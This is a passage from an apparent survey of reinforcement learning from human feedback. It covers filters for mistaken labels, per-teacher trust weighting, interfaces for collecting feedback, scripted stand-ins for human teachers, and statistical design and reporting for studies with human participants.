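Phan and colleagues trained a simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations and on users' reports of what they were thinking. Agents trained with MIMESIS did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested on nine other simulators. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a test with people because simulators can share the same faults. Mehri and colleagues found that many of their 24 simulators behaved much more like one another than like real users.

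## Designing learning systems and their tests for real teachers

A learning system meant for human teachers has to tolerate some wrong labels, and it can't require more labels than people are willing to give. These requirements conflict because the more a method learns from each label, the more harm each wrong label does. Designers therefore have to choose what to protect against, then test with human teachers whether the protection works.

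### Filtering labels that look wrong

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, added a filter to PEBBLE, one of the two learners in the B-Pref tests. The filter relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. A label that strongly contradicts the reward model is therefore more likely than most to be a mistake. At each update, the filter works as follows:

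1. For each label, it calculates the penalty −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the teacher's answer.
2. It sets a threshold of −ln ρ + 0.5ρ + βs. Here ρ is the largest penalty among the labels it used last time, and s is the standard deviation of the penalties. The weight β falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter is lenient at first.
3. It trains the reward model on the labels below the threshold.
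4. It reverses any label with a penalty above 6.9 and trains on the reversed version. At that level, the model gives the teacher's answer less than one chance in 1,000.
5. It leaves out the labels in between, but checks them again at the next update.

The first two terms of the threshold, −ln ρ + 0.5ρ, approximate the lowest penalty a wrong label can have when no correct label has a penalty above ρ. If ρ is 0.3, the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−0.3), or 0.74. A wrong answer to the same question then gets at most 0.26, so its penalty is at least 1.35, which matches the formula. This assumes that the model already fits the correct labels well, which is seldom true at the start. Cheng and colleagues therefore first train the reward model to predict how novel each state is, so that it doesn't begin with random guesses.

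The tests of RIME used scripted teachers that reversed up to 30% of their labels. Averaged over five error rates, RIME succeeded at pressing a button 86% of the time and plain PEBBLE 50%. The two did equally well on a running task. Saving labels conflicted with tolerating mistakes on a walking task, where SURF, a version of PEBBLE that saves effort by labelling some pairs itself, averaged 211, while plain PEBBLE averaged 692 and RIME 838.

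The filter still needs more labels as errors increase. With 500 labels on the walking task, RIME's score fell from 909 at a 10% error rate to 493 at 30%, where doubling the labels raised it to 741. At 40%, increasing the labels from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the score only from 498 to 555.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with people. Five students with no background in robotics taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 100 labels for each algorithm. Each student judged a shuffled mixture of clips from RIME and PEBBLE without knowing which was which. Other studies could copy this simple precaution. RIME did better than PEBBLE and learned to do several backflips in a row.

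The students contradicted the researchers' scripted reward on nearly 40% of pairs. Random errors at that rate had made RIME fail on the running task, so its success on the backflip task suggests that many of the students' disagreements with the scripted reward weren't random errors. The students may have had a different idea of a good backflip. The evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and backflips may be easier to learn from bad labels.

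Muslimani and Taylor list RIME among the papers that used no outside participants, which appears to be a mistake. Correcting it would raise the number of papers with outside participants from 22 of 45 to 23, so "about half" describes their survey better than "fewer than half".

### Learning whom to trust

RIME ignores who gave each label. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, instead learn a trust value α for each expert and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula:

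P(expert prefers σ¹) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R¹ − R⁰))).

Suppose the first clip's predicted return is 2 higher than the second's. An expert with a trust of 1 should choose the first clip 88% of the time. An expert with a trust of 0 is guessing, and one with a trust of −1 should choose the first clip 12% of the time.

The method learns the rewards and the trust values together. At the start, all experts have equal trust and the reward model rates all clips equally, so the first update is close to a majority vote. Once the model begins to separate good clips from bad ones, each label also changes the trust of the expert who gave it, in proportion to

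(answer − P) × (R¹ − R⁰),

where the answer is 1 if the expert chose σ¹ and 0 otherwise. In the example, an expert with a trust of 1 gains 0.24 by choosing the better clip and loses 1.76 by choosing the other one, before the learning rate scales these numbers down. Trust therefore falls if the expert contradicts the model on more than about 12% of such pairs. For someone who guesses, it drifts towards zero and the labels stop counting. For someone who usually contradicts the model, it becomes negative, and the learner treats each answer as evidence for the opposite one.

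If every reward and every trust value changes sign, the formula predicts the same answers, so the method depends on the initial vote to choose between the two solutions. It found the correct reward in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one who tended to give reversed answers, but never found it with one reliable expert and three who tended to give reversed answers.

Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with four scripted experts, one of which gave reversed answers. When the task was to sweep an object into a target, their method succeeded about 85% of the time and RIME about half as often. As they acknowledge, RIME wasn't designed for experts who are consistently wrong. When one expert gave random answers instead, the two methods performed more similarly.

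No people took part in these tests. A person who misunderstands which key means "better" would answer like the reversed expert, but such people are probably rare. When the simulated fourth expert reversed only some answers, the method gave that expert little trust and gained little from inverting the labels. The method also gives each person a single trust value, although a person can judge some things well and others poorly.

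### When the filter removes a sincere view

Both methods treat a teacher's disagreement with the learned reward as evidence that the teacher is unreliable. This is reasonable if all teachers want the same thing, but otherwise it can discount feedback from a reliable teacher who wants something different.

Suppose three people prefer the faster of two walking robots, while a fourth always prefers the steadier one. On pairs where speed and steadiness conflict, a reward model fitted to everyone's labels gives the fourth person's answer a probability of 0.25, which is a penalty of 1.39. In one of Cheng and colleagues' walking tests, RIME's threshold settled at about 0.97, the penalty for a probability of 0.38. At that threshold, RIME would leave out the fourth person's labels on these pairs. The model would then be trained only on labels favoring speed and become more certain. Eventually, RIME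 might reverse the fourth person's labels so that they favor speed too.

A trust value can do wider damage because it affects all of a person's answers. Suppose speed and steadiness conflict in 70% of the pairs, and in the other 30% one robot falls over, which everyone dislikes. If the predicted differences in return are similar across pairs, the fourth person contradicts the model most of the time and gets a negative trust value. The learner then inverts all their answers, including the correct ones about falling.

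A designer can check for this by showing people some of their own discarded pairs again. A person who makes the same choice again probably meant it. This requires extra questions, but only about labels the learner was about to discard. It also helps to count discarded labels by person, since someone with far more than the others may have misunderstood the task or want something different.

If the difference in aims is real, the safest solution is to train a separate reward model for each person or group. Cheng and colleagues did this and never mixed their students' labels. But each person then has to supply enough labels to train a whole agent.

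### Starting with behaviour known to be bad

People waste many of their first labels teaching a learner that random behaviour is bad. Muslimani and Taylor's SDP (Sub-optimal Data Pre-training) teaches this without human labels. It records 50,000 steps of random behaviour, gives each step the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model on this data. The agent then practises briefly before people give their first labels, so that they see new behaviour instead of more random behaviour.

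With scripted teachers, adding SDP significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and never made it significantly worse. In the human study, 12 people used 48 labels to teach a cart to swing up and balance a pole, and 7 used 40 labels to teach a simpler pendulum. Three of the 16 participants did both tasks. Each person trained one agent with SDP and one with plain PEBBLE, and in both tasks the SDP agents did significantly better in final score or in total score over training.

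This is good evidence for a small study, because each person trained both agents and so provided their own comparison. (The paper calls the design "between-subjects", but it is within-subjects.) It is weaker evidence about the general public, since 12 of the 16 people had a background in AI or machine learning. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences between demographic groups, but the groups were too small to rule differences out. On the cart task, SDP's total score over training averaged about 6,200 for people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma and 11,000 for those with degrees, but only three people in the whole study were in the first group.

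SDP requires no human effort, but it assumes that random behaviour is bad at every step. That is nearly true for balancing a pole, but it would be a poor assumption for a household robot that should mostly stay out of the way. Many of the robot's random movements would be harmless, and the reward model would start with a bias against them.

### Judging groups of clips

Another way to save effort is to get several labels from one decision. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that groups clips of similar behaviour in a circular chart. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The interface also suggests comparisons on which its reward models' predictions differ.

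Comparing a group of six clips with a group of four could produce 24 pairs. The system creates only six pairs, enough to use every clip at least once. Kompatscher and colleagues had tried using all the pairs, but the resulting agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning taught a one-legged robot to hop, using this interface and the usual pairwise one. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each, and the researchers varied which came first:

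| Result | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences in the same time | – | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the task reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |
| Sessions with the better agent | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The number of preferences increased partly because one decision about two groups counts as several preferences. These preferences are less informative than the same number of separate judgments, and one wrong decision can add several wrong labels. The better agents are more important, but if the interfaces were equally good, one of them would still come out ahead in at least seven of ten sessions about a third of the time. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for this result.

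Their headline 69% improvement comes from simulations. The simulated user chose groups by looking up the true returns of the clips, which a person can't do. When the researchers allowed each method the same number of preferences, the interactive method's lead over pairwise comparison was no longer significant (p = 0.078).

Participants found the new interface more efficient but harder to use. The person who trained the best agent in the study called it "more cognitively demanding". The interface therefore seems best suited to trained people working in short sessions, and Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips at a time. In an hour-long study with ordinary users, the extra effort might cancel out the gain in efficiency.

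### Ratings, scores, comparisons or advice

No experiment has compared all these forms of feedback with the same people and task. The choice depends mainly on what the teacher knows:

| Form | What the learner gets | When it suits people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating in a few classes | An order for many clips at once | They can keep to one standard for the whole session |
| Numerical score | The size of each difference | They have something definite to measure |
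| Comparison | One ordering per question | They recognise good behaviour but can't put a number on it |
| Advice | An action to take | They know how to do the task and can answer in time |

Comparisons are the safest default when nobody can say exactly what good behaviour is. They give little information per question, which makes ratings attractive for sorting recorded clips. Eight people managed 100 ratings per task, and the results were close to a script's. Advice would not work for teaching a backflip, because few people know which joint to turn at each moment, but it can be more accurate than praise and criticism for a simple task with obvious moves. A designer who chooses praise and criticism also has to decide how to interpret silence and whether to expect less praise as the agent improves.

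Scripted tests are especially misleading when the feedback is a numerical score. In Muslimani and Taylor's scripted experiments, agents with SDP needed as few as 60 scores to match an agent trained on the task reward. But the script gave each two-second clip its exact total reward. A person might give the same clip a 6 today and a 7 tomorrow, and may not know what a 10 looks like until the agent improves. People can come much closer to matching a script when they compare clips instead of scoring them.

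A script can also favour one form of feedback over another. Krening and Feigh used scripted tests to compare an agent that took advice with one that learned from praise and criticism. They converted each piece of advice into praise for the recommended action and criticism of every other action. This has the same fault as the Pac-Man script, which criticised good moves that differed from its own.

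Designers can also reword preference questions to bring people's answers closer to what the learner assumes. This takes almost no effort and sometimes works, though the evidence comes from very small groups.

### Frustration as a result

Krening and Feigh argue that researchers should measure frustration as one of the main results of a test, because people will abandon an agent that is unpleasant to teach. They designed their method, Newtonian Action Advice, around this idea. Score and number of labels do not measure whether anyone would use the system again.

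The name comes from a comparison with physics. Advice works like a push that keeps the agent moving until friction stops it, after which the agent goes back to choosing its own actions. The designer sets how long the push lasts:

steps of advice followed = seconds the advice should last × steps per second.

Krening and Feigh recommend that an agent follow each piece of advice for 2 to 8 seconds as a starting point, and never for less than half a second, because people wouldn't notice that the agent had obeyed. In a game that runs at two steps per second, an agent that follows advice for three seconds would "go right" for six steps. The agent keeps reusing advice until new advice for the same place replaces it.

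Newtonian Action Advice has the agent always obey, because its designers had found that people get frustrated when an agent follows advice only some of the time and seems to ignore them. Policy shaping instead lets the task reward gradually outweigh the person's judgments. This protects the agent from a bad teacher, but the agent may also drop a habit that a good teacher deliberately taught it. With Newtonian Action Advice, the agent keeps the habit even if another route would score better.

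People in the user study found this agent less frustrating to teach than the policy-shaping agent, but that result can't show which part of the design helped. This agent took directions and the policy-shaping agent took praise and criticism, so the two differed in both the form of feedback and how they used it.

To get the benefits of obedience without its risks, a designer could have the agent follow advice at first and then ask the teacher before departing from it. These questions would add interruptions, so the design needs to be tested separately.

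### What a scripted teacher should imitate

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, describe how to build more realistic stand-ins for people. Their "simulated users" are scripted teachers, not language models that play a customer. They list seven traits of human feedback to consider:

- accuracy, or how well the feedback fits the situation
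- availability, since people may be absent or too slow to answer
- latency, which can attach feedback to the wrong state
- reward bias, a preference for giving praise or criticism
- knowledge level, which may be broad or deep and can grow as the person watches
- cognitive bias, including a habit of advising on familiar parts of the task and neglecting the rest
- concept drift, when the person and the agent come to pursue different goals

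B-Pref's scripts cover some versions of the first two traits, but none simulates a teacher who knows one part of a task better than another. The gaps in such a teacher's feedback aren't random. A learner can fill random gaps from neighbouring examples, but it gets no help with a part of the task that the teacher never mentions.

Bignold and colleagues set three principles. Consistency means the script shouldn't do anything the intended users wouldn't do. Completeness means it should be able to do everything they might do. Variation means it should behave like a range of real users, including their rare and mistaken actions, rather than always like the average one. A script that reverses 10% of its labels at random may match the average error rate but fail on variation, because it never simulates a person who misread the instructions and got half the labels wrong.

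They also distinguish three ways to build the script. A probabilistic model copies observed frequencies, so if people praised a kind of move 40% of the time, the script does too. A heuristic model follows fixed rules, which is practical when researchers know little about the users but trust what they know. A stochastic model represents behaviour that fluctuates over time. The probabilistic model is the best choice if there is data from people, but most scripted teachers so far were built without such data, which is their main weakness.

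### A sequence of tests

Krening and Feigh suggest designing for the person's experience, then testing with scripts, and finally running a study with people. Splitting the scripted and human tests into two stages each would catch problems earlier:

1. **A perfect scripted teacher.** This is a test for bugs. If the learner fails with unlimited patience and correct answers, there is no reason to take up people's time. A success at this stage says little about how it will do with people.
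2. **A faulty scripted teacher fitted to pilot data.** A few people label recorded clips, which needs no working agent, and the researchers set the script's faults from their answers. They can then run hundreds of tests and find out which faults break the learner.
3. **A small live pilot.** Three to five people teach the agent itself. This reveals confusing instructions, long waits and people who stop giving feedback, and it gives a rough idea of how much teachers differ.
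4. **A study with non-authors.** The researchers fix the learner's settings, the main measure and the number of participants beforehand. Each person should teach both the new method and a standard one, in varied order and without knowing which is which.

For the second stage, asking some questions twice is a cheap way to separate mistakes from differences in aims. Suppose a person makes independent mistakes at rate e on questions with two possible answers. Their two answers agree with probability

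(1 − e)² + e².

If they agree on 82% of repeated questions, e is 10%. Now suppose the same person contradicts the script on 30% of all pairs. If they want something different from the script on a share d of the pairs, and make mistakes equally often on all of them, then

0.3 = 0.9d + 0.1(1 − d),

which gives d = 25%. Most of the disagreement is therefore steady. A script that reversed 30% of its labels at random would match this person's disagreement rate but be the wrong model of them. A better one would make 10% random errors and follow a different rule on a quarter of the pairs, such as accepting near misses.

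People may remember their first answer, so repeated questions should come much later and in a different order. People also make more mistakes on close pairs than on easy ones, which a single error rate can't capture. Even so, a few repeats would have shown whether error could account for the 40% disagreement among Cheng and colleagues' students.

### Why more runs can't replace more people

The same reinforcement learning code gives different results with different random seeds, so researchers usually train more agents. That is enough when the teacher is a perfect script, because there is only one such teacher. With human teachers, the score also depends on who did the teaching, and running more seeds doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

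Suppose teachers differ in how good their agents are on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that agents taught with the same person's labels vary by 20 points between seeds. With n people and m runs per person, the standard error of the average score is

√(10²/n + 20²/(nm)).

More runs reduce only the second term:

| People | Runs per person | Total runs | Standard error |
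|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 3.2 |

A study with 20 people and one run each gives a slightly more precise answer than a study with five people and ten runs each (5.0 against 5.3), even though it trains only 20 agents instead of 50.

Five people with 1,000 runs each give a slightly better result than the 20 people (4.5 against 5.0), but that takes 5,000 runs. Training more agents can't bring the five-person study much below 4.5, while 50 people with one run each reach 3.2.

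This example assumes that results vary twice as much between seeds as between teachers. If teachers differ more than that, extra runs help even less. When people have labelled a fixed set of recordings, the same labels can train any number of agents, so extra runs take little of people's time. In live training, each new run needs new labels, so it takes almost as much of people's time as recruiting another teacher.

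One run per person, as in Muslimani and Taylor's study, is therefore a sensible design for estimating an average. But a poor result could come from either the teacher or an unlucky seed. Having a few people teach the same agent twice would help separate these two causes.

When each person teaches two agents, the number of participants a study needs depends on how much the difference between each person's two scores varies. If that difference has a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a true average difference of 5 points takes about 128 people. Studies with five or ten people can therefore find only large effects, and a non-significant result from such a study is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

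### What to report

Readers can judge a study with human teachers only if they know who taught, what the researchers told them and how much their results varied. A report should include:

- The number of participants, how the researchers recruited them, their relevant experience and whether any were authors. It should also say whom the researchers excluded and why.
- The exact instructions, examples and practice questions. Muslimani and Taylor print theirs, which makes it possible to see how closely the advice matched the task reward.
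- The length of each session, including breaks and waiting. Cheng and colleagues' students spent about 5 minutes labelling but about 20 minutes in total.
- The number of labels from each person, with ties, skipped questions and labels that a filter removed or reversed.
- Agreement on repeated questions, agreement between people, and agreement with the script, along with the rule the script used.
- Each person's result with each method, and the number of runs behind it. An average can hide one teacher for whom the method failed completely.
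- Frustration, workload and willingness to use the system again, with people's reasons for stopping if they could choose when to stop.

In a small study, publishing each person's results can identify participants, especially if their age, education and ethnicity are listed alongside. Researchers can publish each person's scores but report demographic details only as totals. They can also ask participants for consent to share their anonymised labels. Other researchers could then fit their scripted teachers to those labels instead of guessing.
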